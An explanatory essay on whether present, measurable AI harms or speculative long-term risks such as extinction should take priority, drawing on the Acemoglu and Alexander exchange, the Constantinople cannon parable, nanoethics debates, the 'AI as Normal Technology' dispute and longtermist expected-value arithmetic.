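# Near-term and speculative long-term risks of a new technology: which should come first?

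## What is the argument about Ottoman cannons and superexplosions?

A new technology's near-term risks are harms that are already happening or that people expect soon from the technology as it exists. Its long-term risks are harms that people expect only after the technology has advanced well beyond its present state. Money and expert attention are limited, so people who worry about one group of risks often tell people who worry about the other that they have their priorities wrong. This dispute has gone on in artificial intelligence (AI) since at least the mid-2010s, but it could arise over any technology that keeps getting more powerful.

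People often confuse "long-term" with "speculative" and "existential". A speculative risk is one whose mechanism nobody has observed, so we can't estimate its probability from past frequencies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A risk can be one without being the other. For example, a giant asteroid impact could end humanity, but it isn't speculative, because astronomers know how asteroids hit planets and can count craters to estimate how often it happens.

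### The exchange of 2021

The parable of the cannons and the superexplosions arose from an argument about *The AI we should fear is already here*, a 2021 Washington Post article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He complained that alarm about AI focused on a distant future with superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Almost all progress so far had been in narrow tasks, he wrote, and narrow systems were already doing damage by displacing workers, helping China surveil the Uyghurs, influencing bail and sentencing decisions in American courts, and distorting political discussion on social media.

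Acemoglu worried most about jobs. He cited his research with three colleagues, which found that firms that raised their AI adoption by 1 percent cut their hiring by about 1 percent. Economists who are relaxed about automation reply that it raises productivity, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu thought the AI of 2021 could replace people at some tasks but was too mediocre to produce the gains that would employ them again. He told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and called for government oversight.

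Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Acemoglu within about a week in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) carried on 29 July. His main complaint was that Acemoglu had shown, at most, that AI is dangerous now, and that it did not follow that nobody need worry about it later. Alexander compared this to a writer who points at today's hurricanes and wildfires and infers that climate change cannot cause famine in 2100. Acemoglu had named Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among the people who feared superintelligence, but offered no argument against them.

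Alexander also disputed the evidence for present harm. The hiring study found that establishments exposed to AI were cutting their other hiring, but its summary also reported no discernible link between AI exposure and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. That makes it harder to contrast tangible harms with imaginary ones. Acemoglu was more careful in *Harms of AI* (2021), a working paper from the same year. He granted that no conclusive evidence showed the harms to be imminent or substantial, but argued for studying them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People who study superintelligence give much the same reason for starting early.

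Alexander thought work on present and future AI risks could proceed together. Neither man had yet said why a real future danger might not be worth working on today, but a reader then offered an argument.

### The parable

Alexander reprinted the argument, by a commenter who signs as Dionysus, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. It is set in 1400 in Constantinople, the capital of what is left of the Byzantine Empire. A military engineer has noticed that gunpowder weapons have become more powerful, reliable and portable over the past two centuries. Extending the trend, he publicly warns that these weapons will soon be able to blow up an entire city, and that if everyone keeps using them, all the world's cities will be destroyed and civilisation will end. He wants a Gunpowder Safety Committee to reduce the risk of "superexplosions".

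Dionysus then judges the prediction quite good in hindsight. The trend was real. Nuclear weapons exist, one of them can destroy a city, and a nuclear war could plausibly end civilisation. Yet the committee would have been useless. Nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, the physicists who would explain nuclear fission, would not be born for some five centuries. A rocket that could carry tons of payload across thousands of miles was a fantasy. Dionysus concludes that the engineer could not foresee when the threat would arrive or what form it would take, so he could have done nothing to help the people who made nuclear policy in the twentieth century.

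A more reasonable colleague tells him to forget about superexplosions and worry about Constantinople's walls. The colleague points out that cannons can already batter down all but the strongest fortifications, and that the Ottomans may soon have one that can break these walls too, and asks how the Byzantine Empire will survive that.

The argument is about tractability, meaning how much a given amount of effort reduces a risk. Dionysus concedes that the superexplosion is real and enormous but puts its tractability at zero. This makes his case stronger than Acemoglu's, because Alexander's hurricane example does not rebut the claim that nobody alive can do anything about a real danger. The weakest step is the inference that someone who could not foresee the danger could not have helped to reduce it, since some precautions may work against dangers that nobody yet understands.

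The story also makes a less obvious assumption. Gunpowder never became powerful enough to do what the engineer feared. The bomb came out of nuclear physics, and work on better gunpowder would never have led to it. Another commenter, Deiseach, made this point by imagining a Stone Age man who piles up rocks and has a vision of the great tower in Dubai. He could never build it by piling rocks, because rock has the wrong properties. He would need metallurgy and a theory of mechanics. A third commenter, Eugene Norman, had made a similar argument against Alexander's climate comparison. He said that future warming is more of the warming we already have, whereas nobody has established that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. If the superexplosion had simply been a very big cannon, a committee studying cannons would have learned something about it.

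Alexander answered that people can use such comparisons to prove whatever they like. Anyone who likens AI to a case where worry was foolish will conclude that worry about AI is foolish, and anyone who picks a case where worry was justified will conclude the opposite. He added fireworks to the story. A late Byzantine might have worried that fireworks would keep him awake or blow up in his face, when he should have been rebuilding the city's defences against giant cannons. People who worry about the long term are right if today's AI harms are the fireworks and superintelligence is the cannon, but wrong if today's harms are the cannon and superintelligence is the nuclear bomb. He joked that perhaps everyone should worry only about medium-term risks, so that they can accuse people on one side of fussing over fireworks and people on the other of fussing over nukes.

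This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the parable settles the question about AI. Alexander accepts that long-term worry is misplaced when a danger is as remote from present knowledge as the bomb was in 1400, but he denies that Dionysus has shown whether AI is such a danger. That is hard to know at the time, as the real history of the cannons suggests.

### What happened to the walls

In 1400 the Ottomans were already outside Constantinople, which Sultan Bayezid I besieged from 1394 to 1402. Historians disagree about whether his army had guns. Some hold that it used primitive cannons, while an unsigned essay at Weapons and Warfare calls the references to gunpowder weapons under Bayezid untrustworthy. When the Ottomans returned in 1422, they had large bombards, the heavy siege guns of the period. According to the same essay, the Byzantine writer Kananos reported that these had no effect.

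The practical engineer also overestimated the cannons of his day. Agoston (2013) writes in *War-Winning Weapons?* that even from the middle of the fifteenth century, most states could make few bombards big enough to demolish a castle wall. Hauling them over rough country was difficult, and armies ran short of gunners, shot and powder. Castles usually surrendered for other reasons, such as a lack of food, defenders or relief.

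So a Byzantine who went by the evidence would have had reason to feel calmer in 1422 than in 1400, and many apparently did. *Not with a Crash but a Siege*, Filbin's review of the historian Anthony Kaldellis's new book on the conquest, notes that the failed siege strengthened the belief that the city could hold out again. The city fell in 1453. By the definitions above, the parable's "immediate" danger was a long-term risk, because it was 53 years away when the practical engineer raised it and depended on guns well beyond those of 1400.

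The best-known of those guns was made by Orban, a Hungarian founder who had first offered his skills to the Byzantines. According to HistoryNet, he arrived in Constantinople early in 1452 and offered to cast large bronze guns for Emperor Constantine XI, who ruled little more than the city and had almost no money. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Final Siege and Fall of Constantinople (1453)* follows the Byzantine historian Doukas's account of what happened next. Orban was paid too little to live on, so he left for the court of the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. Mehmed asked if he could build a cannon able to destroy the city's walls. Orban said he could and that he knew the walls well, but that he knew nothing about aiming. He finished the gun in three months. At a test in January 1453, it threw a ball of roughly 600 kilograms nearly a mile.

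Paying Orban a decent salary might not have saved Constantinople, because Mehmed already had other cannon founders. Saruca, who had cast guns for Mehmed's father, led the sultan's team, and Orban joined it late.

 Mehmed would probably have had large guns without him.

Constantine had the walls repaired before the siege, and they were in fair condition. Archbishop Leonardo of Chios later accused two men of embezzling the repair money and leaving the inner walls to decay, but İstanbul Tarihi reports that the charge arose from a quarrel over uniting the Catholic and Orthodox churches, and that inscriptions marking completed repairs named one of the accused. But the city lacked men and the money to pay them.

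Kaldellis estimates that about 60,000 attackers faced about 9,000 defenders at Constantinople, according to The Spectator's *The Byzantine empire ends in an orgy of rape and slaughter* (2026). Yet six weeks into the siege, the defenders had patched the walls, destroyed the Ottoman mines and beaten off every line of attack. In an interview for Greek Reporter's *Why Constantinople’s Fall Was Not Inevitable* (2026), Kaldellis called the outcome "very, very close". He still considers the guns decisive, because two months of bombardment reduced the land walls to rubble and let Ottoman soldiers try to swarm through the breaches. The contemporary historian Kritoboulos went further, writing that cannons decided everything and that the mines were a waste of money, according to a history reproduced at Ellopos, but he wrote in Mehmed's name. *The Art of Renaissance Warfare* notes that the same army,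 with the same commander and weapons, failed at Belgrade three years later.

The guns were probably necessary in 1453, but they were not enough by themselves. The practical engineer picked the right weapon, but it is less clear whether he would have picked the right remedy, because thicker walls would not have supplied the men to hold them.

### Four things under two words

Part of the trouble is that researchers on AI and society mix several different meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", sometimes within a single definition, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. For example, one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

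Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions of a problem, each a matter of degree. "Capabilities" is the level of technology the problem depends on, "impacts" is when its effects occur, "certainty" is how well people understand it, and "extremity" is how severe it would be. The table places the two Byzantine dangers on all four dimensions. The cannon has two entries because it seemed different once Orban was looking for work.

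| | Cannon, seen from 1400 | Cannon, seen from 1452 | Superexplosion, seen from 1400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 53 years away | One year away | 545 years away, counting to 1945 |
| **Level of technology** | Much better guns than those of the day | Guns that founders could already cast | A physics that did not exist |
| **Certainty** | Mechanism known, success against these walls unproven | Mechanism known, with the failure of 1422 on record | Mechanism unknown |
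| **Severity** | Loss of the city and the end of the empire | The same | Loss of cities everywhere, perhaps of civilisation |

The cannon was never a speculative risk in the sense used here, because anyone could watch a stone ball hit masonry. The result was still in doubt, and as late as 1452 some of Mehmed's own advisers compared taking the city to hunting the phoenix. The superexplosion was entirely speculative, and the parable draws most of its force from that rather than from the date. If nuclear weapons had somehow appeared in 1453, a committee founded in 1400 that knew nothing of isotopes would have had just as little idea how to prepare. A city could at least begin to plan for a danger 545 years away if everyone understood how it worked.

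Severity depends on whose losses count. Kaldellis told Greek Reporter that the Ottomans emptied Constantinople when they conquered it, removing and enslaving its whole population. This was not an existential catastrophe as defined above, because humanity easily survived it, but that distinction would have meant little to the city's defenders.

Using only two labels makes some problems easy to miss. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to the lasting effects of existing technology. Present-day algorithms, for example, might entrench an injustice for generations, which would be a long-term harm from a near-term technology. The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied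 that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. Etzioni had responded to a claim about severity with evidence about timing, but the two men actually disagreed about how important the danger was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

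## Why put present, measurable harms first?

As Alexander told Acemoglu, "AI does harm now" doesn't imply "stop worrying about later". Adding a comparison repairs the inference. If money and attention are limited, and the next hour of work would do more good on present harms, then that hour should go to present harms. This conclusion is more modest than Acemoglu's. The later danger could still be real, and perhaps enormous, and the conclusion can stop being true, for example once people have done the easy work on present harms.

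Critics of long-term worry argue for putting present harms first on four main grounds, which are the evidence that these harms exist, the feedback people get from working on them, justice for the victims, and the interest some firms have in talking about something else. Critics usually make these arguments together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The following month a writer at Arc Digital, introducing an essay for the magazine Liberal Currents, granted that existential risk "deserves some attention" but objected that "fixating on apocalyptic scenarios ignores real-world problems involving the actually already existing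 AI". The writer added that society has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that people who oppose those methods find apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction.

This avoids the bad inference, because it is compatible with the later danger. But it combines three claims: the present problems are real, people know how to deal with them, and somebody gains by changing the subject. A reader could accept any one of these and reject the others.

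### Evidence

We know that present harms exist. In 2023, The Boston Globe described how a facial recognition system misidentified Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, who spent nearly a week in jail over purses stolen in a state he had never visited. A catastrophe that depends on technology nobody has built may never happen, and then the effort to prevent it would be wasted. Present harms should come first because effort against them at least addresses a real problem.

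Certainty settles the order only between harms of similar size. If one harm is certain and does 1 unit of damage, and another has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would do 1,000, the expected loss is 1 from the first and 10 from the second. If nobody knows whether the chance is 1 per cent or one in a billion, the two harms are very hard to rank, but the certainty of Reid's arrest doesn't make ranking them any easier.

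Evidence of present harm may also not address what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then compared optimists with pessimists. On both extinction and jobs, the two sides disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts. Guests on one podcast don't represent everyone who argues about AI, and for about three-quarters of the conclusions the models had to fill in at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Still, if the finding is roughly right, documenting another wrongful arrest won't persuade someone who fears extinction, because that person already accepts that such arrests happen.

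The finding about jobs also complicates the evidence argument in another way. Critics usually count job loss among the present harms. Yet when the study compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio, both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would go mostly to a few people, whether displaced workers would recover without government help, and how much to value stability. Most of the feared damage from automation is also still in the future, since even the hiring study behind Acemoglu's article didn't find it across whole occupations or industries. So the evidence argument strongly supports work on wrongful arrests but supports work on mass unemployment much less.

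### Feedback

People who work on a present harm can find out whether their remedy works. A police force that stops arresting people on a facial match alone can count wrongful arrests before and after, and change the rule again if the number doesn't fall. Those preparing for a danger that hasn't arrived can't check their work this way, and may spend decades on a useless precaution without noticing. Work on present harms also trains the regulators and engineers needed for later problems. So present harms should come first, even for someone who cares only about the later danger.

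The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Responding to a commentator who thinks AI's cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release, they prefer to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they write that getting policy in order matters "for all future interventions on technological harm" as well as for the current round. They also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This reluctance is a weak point in the argument, because governments can't learn from work they don't do.

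A more basic difficulty is that lessons carry over only if the later problem resembles the earlier one. The siege of 1422 gave the Byzantines experience with a weak version of the danger, but they drew the wrong lesson from it about the strong version.

Some dangers may also allow only one attempt at preventing them. Two of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues compared agree about the current state of the technology but disagree on this point. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in a continuing contest. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, argued that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Practice on present harms is the best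 preparation available if LeCun is right. If Yampolskiy is right, it can still teach general skills, such as how to run a competent inspectorate, but it can't show whether the final safeguard will hold.

### Justice

AI systems are harming identifiable people now, and much of the harm falls on people who have little say in how the systems are built or used. People who have been wronged have a claim to a remedy, and a larger benefit to someone else doesn't cancel that claim. So society must address these people's claims now rather than make them wait until it has dealt with the risk of extinction.

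This argument doesn't depend on adding up benefits, so it is harder to rebut by claiming a larger benefit elsewhere. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini emphasised it in a 2023 article for The Boston Globe, which pointed to AI systems that reinforce the marginalisation of people of colour, women and LGBT+ people, particularly in criminal justice and health care. Both also took the risk of extinction seriously. They were research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had just coordinated a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

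Critics objected to a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently left Google to warn about future systems. CNN asked him why he hadn't spoken up in 2020, when Google fired Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its Ethical AI team who had raised concerns about present harms. Hinton answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the possibility of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He may well be right about which danger is greater, but that is a poor reason for staying silent, because supporting a colleague in 2020 would not have taken effort away from preventing extinction.

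The obvious reply is that victims of a later catastrophe would also have claims. A person's death in 2040 would be no less serious if nobody could have identified the victim in 2026. Many of these potential victims are already alive, including people whom AI systems are harming today.

I think the justice argument is about who owes what to whom. A company whose software sends an innocent man like Reid to jail owes him a remedy, whatever safety researchers choose to study. That duty competes with research on superintelligence only when both need the same thing, such as a regulator's time. The argument then gives Reid a strong claim to some of it, but doesn't show that he and others like him should get all of it.

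Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the choice between present harms and possible future ones. They trace both to corporations' incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. If they are right, rules that change those incentives would help with both.

### Interests

AI firms cause much of the present harm, and rules against it would cost them money now. Talk of a distant superintelligence costs them little and makes their products sound powerful. The public should therefore discount such talk and look first at the present harms, which the firms would prefer to ignore.

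Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave some evidence for the premise about money. AI companies had said in general terms that they wanted regulation, but resisted specific proposals that would interfere with their business, such as limits on training data to reduce bias and recourse for people whose data they had taken. *Prospect* applies the argument to the alarm of September 2026. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." The magazine complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best about its dangers, and paid little attention to critics outside the industry. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert.

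A speaker's motives matter when the audience has only the speaker's word as evidence, though they can't make a claim about AI false. A bare estimate of "more than 10 per cent" from an employee of an AI company comes close to this. The right response is to ask for reasons that an outsider can check, because if those are good, it no longer matters who gave them.

The evidence about motive is also mixed. Coxon and Hinton both left their employers, and Prospect itself notes that Bostrom published a book of such warnings in 2014. Some leaders of AI companies responded to the alarm by calling for a collective slowdown. That is an unusual way to advertise, although a slowdown that also binds rivals might benefit a company that is already ahead.

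A firm could just as easily profit if everyone regarded its product as ordinary software that needs no special rules. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) criticizes left-wing writers who dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete and treat questions about their future abilities as closed. It grants that there are good reasons to dislike AI, but argues that "disliking something and ignoring it are different activities". People who distrust AI companies have more reason than most to study what those companies are trying to build.

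### Nordmann's "if and then"

Philosophers had a similar debate about nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Some ethicists had begun to discuss what would follow if it let people live forever or connect their minds to machines. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argued that they were making a logical mistake and wasting effort.

Nordmann criticised a pattern of reasoning in which someone suggests that a technology might be possible, then names a consequence that demands attention now. He accepted that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. The mistake is to turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts research on ageing will succeed in time is complicit in murder. That claim treats a possibility as a fact and implies that people are obliged to support the research.

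Nordmann described two ways in which people lose sight of the "if." One is extrapolation. Around 2006, patients who could not move were able to use implanted electrodes and great concentration to spell out words on a computer at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that spelling by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there is no trend from one to the other, however fast the spelling gets. Deiseach made the same objection with the example of the Stone Age man and his rocks.

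The other way is to reverse the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann took this to mean that if we can't be sure something is impossible, we must take it seriously. He thought that people who want others to act should first produce evidence of a threat, as those who warned about global warming did. They persuaded the public that the warming trend was real without assuming any scientific breakthrough, then looked for ways to slow it rather than asking ethicists to work out a morality for life underwater.

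Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource. Speculation about machines that read thoughts, for example, drew attention away from deep-brain stimulation, which already existed and could alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that whether a scenario is speculative is beside the point. She argued that ethicists who refused to consider seemingly far-fetched scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance and abandon some of their most important projects. She thought they should concentrate on whatever would do most to bring about what is valuable, even if that meant working on problems that are neither current nor the most likely to arise. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

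If a development has a 1 per cent chance of happening, its consequences should count at 1 per cent of their full weight. Nordmann is therefore right to attack reasoning that gives them full weight, and Roache is right to complain that a rule against speculation gives them none. But Roache's own standard requires some estimate of the chance, and nobody had a good one in the cases Nordmann cites.

Later writers have mostly tried to give speculation a limited role. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, allows it if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but denies that the result is applied ethics. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, similarly argues that extreme cases can help to test moral theories but can do harm in applied ethics by diverting attention from urgent problems. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023),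 by contrast, defends speculative work as preparation, because it can identify research questions and clarify concepts before a technology becomes imminent.

The dispute has since extended to quantum technology and AI. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, warn that ethicists of quantum technology may repeat the mistakes of nanoethics by exaggerating how new their problems are, but also see a risk in dismissing every development as nothing new. The political scientist Henry Farrell applies a version of Nordmann's complaint to AI in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* (Programmable Mutter). He writes that people who expect a sudden transformation interpret the present only through that imagined future, so today's concerns matter to them only if they affect how the transformation turns out.

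Visions of advanced AI now pass Nordmann's own test for reasonable extrapolations, which is surprising because in 2007 he gave human-level AI as an example of a future that "remains incredible". He thought people could apply the test without judging the scenarios themselves, by checking whether the scenarios underwrite research that somebody is funding now. By 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Alexander, could quote Altman saying that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use to do AI research faster. A vision that guides spending at large companies passes the test, whether or not it ever comes true. Nordmann would still want ethicists to examine the research and the promises behind it rather than life after superintelligence.

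### Is "speculative risk" a useful category?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful case for treating speculative risks differently. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

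Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish epistemic from stochastic uncertainty, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes and then criticises. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the uncertainty was epistemic. It came from the limits of their measurements, and further observation resolved it. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the uncertainty is mostly stochastic, because events are unpredictable and more observation is unlikely to settle the matter.

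Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and could find out through research. The asteroid was therefore a speculative risk by their definition, though not by the one used so far. They consider catastrophe from an AI that pursues the wrong goals speculative because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may not hold for real systems.

Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 1 unit would certainly prevent it. If the risk is known to be 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2 units, so the precaution is worth buying. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is zero and a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent. The overall risk is still 2 per cent, so anyone who has to decide today should still buy the precaution. But if a study costing 0.1 units could reveal which is true, it would be better to pay for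 the study first and buy the precaution only if the risk is real. This lowers the average cost from 1 unit to 0.2. Uncertainty that a study could resolve in time can therefore be a good reason to do research first, but it is not a reason to ignore the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem largely to agree. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review by oliviahelens, says they make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That risk strengthens the case for reducing uncertainty first. A review at Jotwell points out that their argument against such measures doesn't extend to laws on the harms of current AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

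The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of 2025, rejects this reasoning. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) reads Narayanan and Kapoor as suggesting that policymakers should not focus on speculative risks, though it acknowledges that they make no explicit recommendation. It objects that the category of speculative risk is incoherent, because forecasters have no agreed objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the probability of both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 per cent, but everyone else has to argue from incomplete information. The AI case is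 harder, but the group considers this a difference of degree.

This shows that the boundary is blurred but doesn't quite refute the distinction. Forecasters disagree about whether the risk of nuclear war is 16 or 40 per cent, but they agree that it isn't zero, because the weapons exist and a country has used them. Narayanan and Kapoor were asking whether a risk might be zero.

The AI Futures Project also objects that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. It cites a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that this one depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well outside China. The growthers were right. The group anticipates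 the complaint that it has picked a convenient example and passed over false alarms such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It says it is asking only that people who are very uncertain not act as if they were certain of safety.

COVID-19 is weak support for taking AI catastrophe seriously. Doctors already knew that respiratory viruses cause pandemics, and this one was visibly spreading. The example shows that people can demand too much proof about a mechanism they already understand, but it shows much less about how seriously to take one that nobody has seen.

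Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some preparation comes too early. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They expect people to be better able to prepare for whatever follows normal AI once normal AI has arrived. The AI Futures Project guesses that this means waiting 50 to 100 years, though Narayanan and Kapoor give no number. In response, it lists four problems that people now wish someone had tackled decades ago: climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but thinks this is a reason to spend less effort on them, not to ignore them.

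The four examples are good evidence against postponing work on a long-term risk, but weaker evidence about speculative risks, because the basic causes in those cases were known. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics too freely could know that bacteria develop resistance, and could have prescribed fewer. An engineer in 1780 who wanted to prevent accidents with electric power had no comparable advice to follow.

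## When does a later catastrophe make near-term fixes irrelevant?

Someone can accept that present harms are real and fixable, and still think it pointless to fix them if everyone is about to die. They might mean that the catastrophe would cancel whatever the fix achieved, or that the catastrophe would be so large that preventing it matters more than any fix, whether or not the fix lasts. Simple arithmetic is enough to refute most of the first claim, but the second is much harder to answer.

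### How much of a fix survives

Imagine a health programme that saves 1,000 lives a year for 50 years, unless a catastrophe puts an end to it. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The programme saves its thousand lives in year t only if the world has got through t years, and the chance of that is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. To get the expected benefit, multiply each year's lives by the chance of getting that far, and add up the years:

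1,000 × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)⁵⁰]

With no risk of catastrophe, the programme saves 50,000 lives in total. The table shows the total at three hazard rates, and how it changes if the programme takes 50 years to set up and saves lives only in years 51 to 100.

| Hazard rate | Expected lives saved, years 1 to 50 | Expected lives saved, years 51 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 48,700 | 46,400 |
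| 1 per cent | 39,100 | 23,700 |
| 10 per cent | 8,950 | 46 |

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the catastrophe has about a 40 per cent chance of arriving within 50 years. The programme still keeps 78 per cent of its value, because it has usually delivered much of its benefit before the catastrophe comes. It loses half its value only when the rate reaches about 3 per cent a year, or roughly a one-in-four chance per decade. It becomes nearly worthless only if the catastrophe is close or the benefit comes late.

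Some well-known alarming estimates are far below 10 per cent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six (cited in Thorstad 2023, *High risk, low reward*). That is about 0.2 per cent a year, and at that rate the programme would save more than 47,000 lives. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years implies an annual risk about five times as high. If the risk stayed at exactly 10 per cent a decade, the programme would still save about 38,700 lives. The objection works for someone who is sure the world will end in four years, because the programme could then save at most 4,000 people.

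The model overstates the programme's value because it counts a life as saved even if the catastrophe kills the same person a year later. If each rescued person would live another 40 years without a catastrophe, and we count only the years they can expect to get, the programme keeps about 96 per cent of its value at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, 64 per cent at 1 per cent, and 4 per cent at 10 per cent. Other fixes lose much less. For example, if a new rule spares an innocent man a week in jail, he has the full benefit by the end of that week, and a catastrophe in 2050 would not undo it.

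In the same model, cutting the hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent raises the programme's expected benefit from 39,100 lives to about 40,000. Protecting the benefits of other programmes is therefore a poor reason to spend much on prevention. The case for prevention has to rest on the losses from the catastrophe itself, which may be enormous. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the same cut lowers expected deaths by eight million in the first year.

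### The argument from size

Eight million expected deaths is far more than the programme prevents. But many philosophers think that counting only people now alive leaves out most of the loss. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the two death tolls would differ by only 80 million. Parfit still thought the second war would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries and their descendants might live on for an immense length of time.

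In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much there is to lose. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about ten trillion, and supposed that each could sustain ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a tiny share of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

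The argument doesn't depend on space travel. In a 2013 version, Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation, or about 2,500 times the value of the health programme at a hazard rate of 1 per cent.

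In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill turned this way of thinking into a general doctrine. Strong longtermism, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, holds that the effects on the far future matter most in anything people do now. Greaves and MacAskill defend it both as a claim about which actions have the best results and as a claim about what people ought to do. They point out that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth might stay habitable for a billion years. They estimate that the early searches for dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost 14 cents for each life saved in expectation, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving someone from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000.

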